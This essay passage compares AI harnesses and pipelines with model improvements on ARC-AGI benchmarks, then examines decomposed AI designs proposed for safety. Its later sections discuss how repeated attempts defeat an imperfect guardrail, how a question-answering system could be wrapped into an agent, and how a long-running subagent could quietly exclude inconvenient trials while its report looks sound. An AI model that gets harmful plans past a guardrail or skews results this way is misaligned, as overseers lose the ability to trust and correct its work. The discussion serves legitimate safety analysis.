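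The dispute affects how well a pipeline could keep up. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, a hundred samples will include a correct answer 87% of the time. If training raises the success rate to 60%, three samples will include one 94% of the time. The trained model needs far less computation, but a pipeline on the base model could still compete if it had a good verifier and could draw a lot of samples. If training also adds abilities, there will be problems that no amount of sampling from the base model can solve.

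### The same structure outside the model

Much of the evidence about overtaken pipelines comes from the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts.

In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested how much a harness can add to a model with its built-in reasoning switched off. They ran DeepSeek V3.2 in non-thinking mode on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In their pipeline, five model calls look for patterns in the examples and summarise them. Five more turn the summaries into programs, and code runs each program on the example pairs. A second design can also backtrack when its program fails, by starting two new pattern-finding calls and passing them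 the ideas that have already failed.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One call, answer only | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| One call, reasoning written before the answer | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Pipeline | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| Pipeline that can backtrack | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The single calls submitted one answer and the pipelines submitted two, but the first pipeline still solved 54.75% with one answer. Its score fell by 5.75 points without a tool that lets the program-writing calls record private thoughts, but by only 0.75 points without the chance to correct a program after a failed test.

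A harness can therefore supply some of the branching and backtracking that a reasoning model does for itself. It is less clear that this is worth the money, because the pipelines cost 60 to 155 times as much as a single call with written reasoning, and a vote over many such calls might have closed some of the gap. Thinking was also off throughout the comparison, so we can't tell how much either pipeline would add to the same model with thinking on.

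### Land's solver for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a pipeline for it in late 2025. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the solver. It generates up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from a text version of the puzzle, ten from a picture of it, and eleven from programs that the models write. If the early candidates strongly agree, the solver stops. Otherwise, three GPT-5.2 judges each read the reasoning behind all the candidates side by side and choose two answers. The two answers with the most points become the solver's attempts.

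The table shows part of the leaderboard as it stood on 3 February 2026, when the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, announced Land's result. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro alone comes from Chollet and colleagues.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's pipeline | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
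| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |

The 54.0% entry is from Poetiq's harness, which repeatedly refines its answers, not from a standalone model as Land describes it. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points. GPT-5.2 scored within about a point of the 54.0% without a harness, at a sixteenth of the price.

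Land analysed his own run on the public puzzles, which contain 167 test grids. At least one candidate was right on 144 of them, and the full system solved 128. Submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120, so most of the score came from sampling and counting. The judges recovered seven correct answers that were in the minority. On one grid, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, and the judges picked the only correct candidate. They solved an eighth grid by combining parts of several wrong candidates.

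Presenting the puzzle in different forms also helped. Of the 130 grids that received all 29 candidates, 15 were solved by only one kind of candidate: programs solved seven, pictures six and text two. One puzzle seems to require magnifying a small region of the grid. Seven of the ten picture-based candidates got it right, but none of the eleven programs did.

Some of Land's most useful results are about structure he removed. He tried telling the models to identify objects first, then describe the transformation, then apply it. He also tried suggesting common patterns such as symmetry, passing hints from one call to the next, and requiring a strict output format. He reports that the more prescriptive the prompt was, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. His explanation is that a model uses part of its reasoning to follow instructions, and that candidates produced from the same template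 tend to contain the same mistake. The prompt he kept contains little more than the puzzle and a request to explain the answer.

This fits Sutton's warning against building in how people think they think. But Land gives no scores for most of these trials and did not compare independent samples with successive refinements on an equal budget. Poetiq's result shows that refinement can help in other designs, and some of Land's candidates also came from a model that wrote a program, ran it and revised it. In most of the versions that hurt performance, a person had fixed the stages and what passed between them in advance.

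### How long the lead lasted

Nine days after Land's result, Google reportedly reached 84.6% with an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly reached 92.5% in July 2026. Land had submitted his solver on 15 December, so it stayed ahead of later models for about two months.

Deep Think may itself be a pipeline, in which case it isn't an example of a single run beating one. Google has described it as using parallel thinking, in which the model explores several ideas at once and can combine them. Google has not published enough detail to show how closely this resembles sampling and judging. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, student notes on a Stanford lecture by Noam Brown of OpenAI, Liu also lists combining several samples among the ways reasoning models use extra computation. A customer who sends one request may therefore be using a pipeline that the provider runs.

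Chollet and colleagues had predicted something similar in January. They expected providers to move general improvements from refinement harnesses behind their APIs, the interfaces through which customers use a model, but thought the best results on particular tasks would still depend on specialised knowledge and on verifiers outside the model. On this view, providers will probably build a general judging step into their products, but a company will probably still have to supply its own test of whether an invoice is correct.

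Neither of the later scores measures what Land's pipeline would add to the newer models, so they don't settle the better-model test. Land's pipeline had about 42% fewer failures than GPT-5.2 at its highest setting. By a rough calculation, the same reduction would add about 3 points to a model that scores 92.5%, compared with 20 points originally. If the cost again rose about twentyfold, few users would want to pay it. Land expects the gap between his design and its best component to narrow as models improve.

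### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

Changing the harness greatly affected even a very strong model's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with unstated rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's September 2026 model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation to fit in the context.

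| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Total cost, Standard (rounded) | Total cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter scored much higher than the Standard harness at every reasoning effort setting, and cost less. With reasoning effort set to none, it beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. On the games that both harnesses solved at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens.

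OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the model's low scores to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its moves but not of the plan behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

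OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for a poor score, and it recommends its own API as the remedy. ARC Prize's later measurements with Astra make OpenAI's explanation much more credible, although they too cover only one company's model.

One reading of these results is that harnesses still matter for the best models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this view, pointing out that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. It adds that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness Nvidia built. An evaluator who had tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what a developer could do with documented settings.

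But the successful harness helped the model continue its own earlier work. It did not divide the task or use competing candidates, votes or specialist roles. The Standard harness was closer to a pipeline, because each new move began with only what had been kept from previous calls. The results are therefore evidence against one common feature of pipelines, bounded calls that start with a fresh context. They provide little evidence about sampling or verification, which neither harness added.

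The second reading seems better supported, but the cause is still uncertain. The adapter scored 96.7% with effort set to none. If that setting switches off hidden reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, and compaction may have mattered more than retained reasoning. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives separate scores for the two changes.

Astra also built its own structure. ARC Prize tried it in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare those predictions with what happened. A person could have divided the work the same way, but would have needed to know the game first.

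### Forecasts about harnesses

Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, said in June 2025 that "the ideal harness is no harness" (Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*). He recalls that engineers once combined many calls to GPT-4o to imitate reasoning. Reasoning models then made much of this work unnecessary, and he says that adding it back often makes results worse. He expects the same to happen to current scaffolds and to routers that choose between models. He grants that they can be worth building for now, but advises developers not to spend six months on something that a new model may replace in six months.

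Brown works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI and thinks that very large numbers of AI systems, cooperating and competing over a long time, could achieve far more than one. But he criticizes most earlier work in the area for relying on hand-made rules. He also expects data collected for fine-tuning to remain useful, because a developer can apply it to the next model.

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes work moving gradually from harness to model in a cycle he calls "train, absorb, shed". Developers train a model inside a harness, the model learns to do part of the harness's work, and engineers delete that part. His examples include GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained to compact its own context, and Claude Code, whose developers recently deleted 80% of its system prompt. He expects permissions to stay outside the model, since they would effectively place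 no limits on a model that controlled them.

*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a 2026 blog post, describes Lance Martin's work on a research agent. His first version used parallel calls to write separate sections of a report, partly because models could not yet use tools reliably. Once models could do so, he rebuilt the system but kept the parallel writing, and the sections did not fit together. The reports improved after he moved all the writing to a single final step. The post quotes the researcher Hyung Won Chung's advice to "add structure for the level of compute you have, then remove it".

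Jerry Liu disagrees. In Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026), he says that the harness is everything, and that the value users get from AI is limited mainly by their ability to arrange its context and workflow. The article notes that people who sell models or harnesses tend to favour whichever they sell. It also cites tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which Claude Code and Codex did no better than a basic scaffold.

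Academic evidence partly supports both camps. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance in their data than models did. In some cases, the same model was a hundred times more efficient in one scaffold than in another. But a scaffold that helped one model could do little for another or even hinder it, which suggests that developers can't count on keeping a gain when they change models.

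A third-party harness can also outperform the one a model's developer provides. The blog post reports that Letta Code, a harness built around long-term memory, scored 59.1% with Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Code scored 41.6% with the same model. The benchmark rewarded memory, and Claude Code was deliberately built with little support for it. With GPT-5.1 Codex and Gemini 3, Letta Code came close to the developers' own harnesses but did not beat them.

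These comparisons show that harnesses matter at a given time, which most people who predict they will disappear would accept. Testing that prediction requires running the same harness with successive models and removing one component at a time. This can be expensive. A full run of Land's solver on the public puzzles cost about $2,400, so he never measured what most of its components contributed, even with the models he built it for.

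## Decomposed designs proposed for safety

If better models keep taking over the work of pipelines, accuracy will become a weaker reason to build pipelines. Some safety researchers would still want the structure because they expect small, separate pieces of work to be easier to inspect and less likely to serve unwanted goals. Their proposals differ in what they divide up and in what extra computation is meant to do.

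### Four proposals

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of AI services (CAIS) instead of one general agent. It defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is a translation system, which translates a text and then stops, however much it knows about chemistry or history. He argues that such a collection could deliver the value of general-purpose AI because one of its services would develop new ones.

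Most of the extra computation in this design goes into development. Drexler points out that developers can use far more computation to build a service than the service needs for a typical task. He accepts that individual components may be opaque, but argues that the whole system can still be transparent. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judges that his abstract model fits reality quite well, although language models are very different from anything he had anticipated. Test-time scaling fits the model less well because it uses large amounts of computation on single tasks.

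Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use decomposition to train a model on questions that are too hard for a person to answer or grade directly. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats three steps:

1. Split: a person divides a question into easier subquestions, and copies of the current model answer them.
2. Combine: the person uses those answers to answer the original question.
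3. Train: the model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round.

This resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, with the person and the copies in place of the tree search, but it needs no external score such as a win or a loss. One of the test tasks is equivalent to finding where a card ends up after 40 repetitions of the same shuffle. This splits into two questions: where the card is after 20 shuffles, and then where a card in that position goes after 20 more. Once the model can answer for 20 shuffles, the copies together can answer for 40, and the model can learn from their answers.

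The models learned all five test tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. A hand-written program divided up the tasks, so the experiments don't show whether people can do this for interesting real-world tasks.

Iterated amplification needs only a small improvement from extra computation. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one, they may be poor value for a customer, but the model can still learn from their answers. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to discard the decomposition and reach answers in its own way. People can therefore read the steps that produced the training data, but may not be able to read the steps the finished model takes.

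Ought, a research organisation, studied whether difficult work can be divided this finely. Its *Factored Cognition* invites readers to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with the help of 100 fast copies of themselves who also have 15 minutes each. These helpers provide about 25 hours of work. If each helper has 100 helpers too, the total is about 2,500 hours. More computation therefore allows a larger tree of short tasks without any worker thinking for longer. Ought later applied the idea to process supervision, in which people check or reward a model's reasoning steps instead of only its final result.

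*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that answers questions and takes no other action. One part generates theories that could explain the data, favoring simpler ones. The other averages the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. If two equally probable theories give a planned action a 60% and a 2% chance of causing harm, the average is 31%, whereas a system that had settled on the second theory would report 2%. Scientist AI could therefore serve as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the probability of harm is too high.

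Of these proposals, Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI comes with the boldest claim about computation. They argue that because its training objective has a single best solution, more computation should bring the system closer to the correct probabilities and make it both safer and more accurate. They expect more computation to make agents less safe, because it makes more dangerous plans possible. But their guarantee for Scientist AI holds only in the limit as computation grows, and they know of no tests of these training methods at the scale of leading models. They also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results, and an ordinary harness could automate these steps.

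### Experiments on factored cognition

Ought (2020) tested the idea with people. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

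The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

| What the judges saw | Claims classified correctly | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. The figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass marks for each row after seeing the results. Other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Ought calls the method brittle and says the results don't show whether adding subclaims made a real difference.

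Some errors came from the limit on what each judge could see. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread across the review and hard to condense into a short quotation.

Ought hoped that larger arguments would work better, but the rule that every step must pass makes this difficult. The arguments with subclaims averaged 4.2 steps. With the same branching, an argument five levels deep would have about 150 steps. If judges passed each sound step 99% of the time, independently of the others, a completely sound argument of that size would pass 22% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would pass 86% of the time.

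Later tests used language models. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports that decomposition let GPT-3 do arithmetic it could not do directly. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, tried more practical tasks for Ought's research assistant, Elicit. They started with a program that finds the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answers a question from it, then repeatedly inspected its failures and improved the steps responsible. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% at reporting whether participants kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about language-processing papers. The placebo test had only 20 papers, so its gain was eight more correct answers.

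The readable steps made the failures easy to diagnose. The original program wrongly reported no placebo in 14 trials, and every time it had failed to find the passage that described the placebo most clearly. Reppert and colleagues then used two approaches together. One worked through the trial's treatment groups, as the researchers did when reading a paper themselves, and the other asked the same question about every paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy at detecting a placebo rose from 71% to 98%, and almost all of the gain came from questioning every paragraph. Sutton would probably have expected this, because that procedure is the more general of the two.

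The puzzle experiments of 2025 and 2026 show that results depend heavily on the information passed between steps. MAKER could divide Towers of Hanoi into steps about as small as Ought had imagined because each call received the complete position. For some of the film reviews, by contrast, no short quotation contained everything a judge needed. Pushkin and Abbé likewise got better results by giving difficult steps more context.

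### What happens to the safety properties as the budget grows

The proposals rely, to different degrees, on three properties:

- Bounded subtasks: each call does a limited piece of work with limited time and permissions.
- Readable results: a person can understand what passes between calls, and any written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.
- No long-run goal: no component pursues an aim over a long stretch of work.

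The safety of Scientist AI depends mainly on its having no goals, while the safety of process supervision depends mainly on readable steps. Some common ways of using more computation preserve these properties better than others.

| Mechanism | Bounded subtasks | Readable results | No long-run goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Kept if each sample is short | Kept, but soon too many to read | Kept if each sample is short |
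| Verification | Kept | Kept with tests and proofs, weaker with bare scores | Kept |
| Revision loop | Kept for each call, lost for the loop | Kept if the loop stores its notes as text | Weakened, because the loop keeps one target |
| Orchestration | Kept only if subtasks stay small | Kept where calls hand over work | Weakened, because the orchestrator holds the whole plan |
| Long reasoning | Lost | Uncertain | Lost for the length of the task |

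Sampling repeats a call without changing it, so running a six-hour agent a hundred times doesn't make any of the runs more bounded. More computation also doesn't make people read faster, so at some point another program has to read the outputs.

Verification can preserve all three properties and still protect less as computation grows. If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans, an agent that proposes 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, but that doesn't limit the number of attempts. Picking the highest-scoring answers also favours answers that the scorer overrates, even if no component is trying to exploit its errors.

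In a revision loop, each call may be short and without memory of earlier ones, but the loop stores drafts and scores and pursues the same target for hundreds of rounds. The code that connects the calls can therefore introduce long-run goals. Bengio and colleagues fear that someone might turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way.

The effect of orchestration depends on how it uses the extra computation. Reading 500 documents instead of 50 adds more subtasks of the same size, but giving each subagent a day instead of a minute removes the bounds on each subtask.

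Long reasoning shows how a model reached its answer only if the provider reveals it and the text reflects what the model did. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared one continuous chain of reasoning with subquestions that the model answered in separate contexts. Using separate contexts made the reasoning much more faithful but kept only some of the accuracy gained from the continuous chain. One likely reason for the greater faithfulness is that a model answering a subquestion without seeing the main question can't fit its answer to a conclusion it already favours. The experiment used models from 2023, so the size of the effect may have changed. The best ARC-AGI-3 runs instead used a harness that preserved hidden reasoning between requests.

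Of these mechanisms, only generating short samples and checking them with a program can use much more computation while keeping all three properties, but many tasks have no such program.

### One literature review, two designs

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether melatonin helps adults fall asleep faster. A short-step design could find the relevant trials, judge the risk of bias in each and combine the evidence, following the process that Reppert and colleagues describe for human reviewers.

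A pipeline that writes a review of clinical trials starts with 200 papers and uses one model call per paper to judge whether it is relevant. The 40 relevant papers then get five calls each. Each call answers one question, such as whether the trial used a placebo, and quotes the passage that supports the answer. Code checks that the quotation appears in the paper, and another call checks that it supports the answer. A final call writes the review from the resulting table, bringing the total to 601 calls. A person who spends two minutes on each answer can check 30 of the 200 answers in an hour, and can trace any error to the call that made it.

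A subagent design gives the same three stages to three long-running agents. Each works for several hours, chooses its own searches, decides when it has finished and passes a two-page report to the next. A diagram of the system still shows finding, assessing and combining, but the reason for excluding a particular trial is now somewhere in a transcript of perhaps 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words. Reading one transcript at 250 words a minute takes 20 hours, and the reason may be missing from it if the provider hides the model's reasoning.

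Each subagent also works toward a goal for hours. If the agent assessing trials had been rewarded in training for reviews that readers found convincing, it might tend to exclude trials that complicate the conclusion, and its two-page report could still look reasonable.

A developer could move from the short-step design to the subagent design through a series of changes, each of which might well improve the review. Asking all five questions in one call avoids rereading the paper. Letting that call look up the trial's registration could reveal results the paper left out. Keeping notes from one paper to the next makes the judgments more consistent. Together, however, these changes turn 200 small tasks into one long one. The amount of work between one readable result and the next is therefore a better guide to these safety properties than the number of boxes in the diagram.

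### Whether readable structure can compete

The best argument that structured pipelines can scale is that checking each step may save computation. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each correct 90% of the time. If the system can check every step perfectly and repeat only those that fail, it runs about 22 steps on average. If it can check only the final result, 12% of complete runs pass, so it needs about eight runs on average, or 164 steps.

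The advantage shrinks with weaker checks but remains. If each check accepts a fifth of wrong results, checking every step gives a completely correct result 64% of the time, compared with 41% for checking only at the end. These figures assume that errors are independent and exclude the resources used for checking. They also assume that a single step is as easy to check as the final result, which is often false. For example, a test can show whether a finished program works, but there may be no test for the plan behind it.

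The opposing argument is that developers compete on results and will keep any design that improves results, whether or not people can read its workings. Reppert and colleagues themselves expected outcome-based training to "crush" process supervision on performance unless someone built scalable tools to support it. When developers train the parts of a system together for one final score, nothing in the training keeps the messages between the parts understandable. For example, MuZero's internal states only had to be useful for predicting good moves. Christiano and colleagues grant that solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems.

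Drexler disputes part of this, arguing that competition provides little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, because quality matters more than speed in strategic planning and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. This may keep a person in charge of the final choice, but it doesn't make the work behind the options readable, so that person may never learn why the system rejected other plans.

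The selection argument seems stronger where an automatic score exists, because developers can see immediately how much readability lowers it. Short, checked steps have a better chance in work such as literature reviews, where the final result is hard to grade but many of the steps are easy to check. Even there, a customer may prefer the more polished review without knowing which is more accurate. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical measures also need support from laws and regulation. For example, a health agency could require a reason and a supporting quotation for every excluded trial. The short-step design could record these as it went, while the subagent design would have to reconstruct them afterwards.
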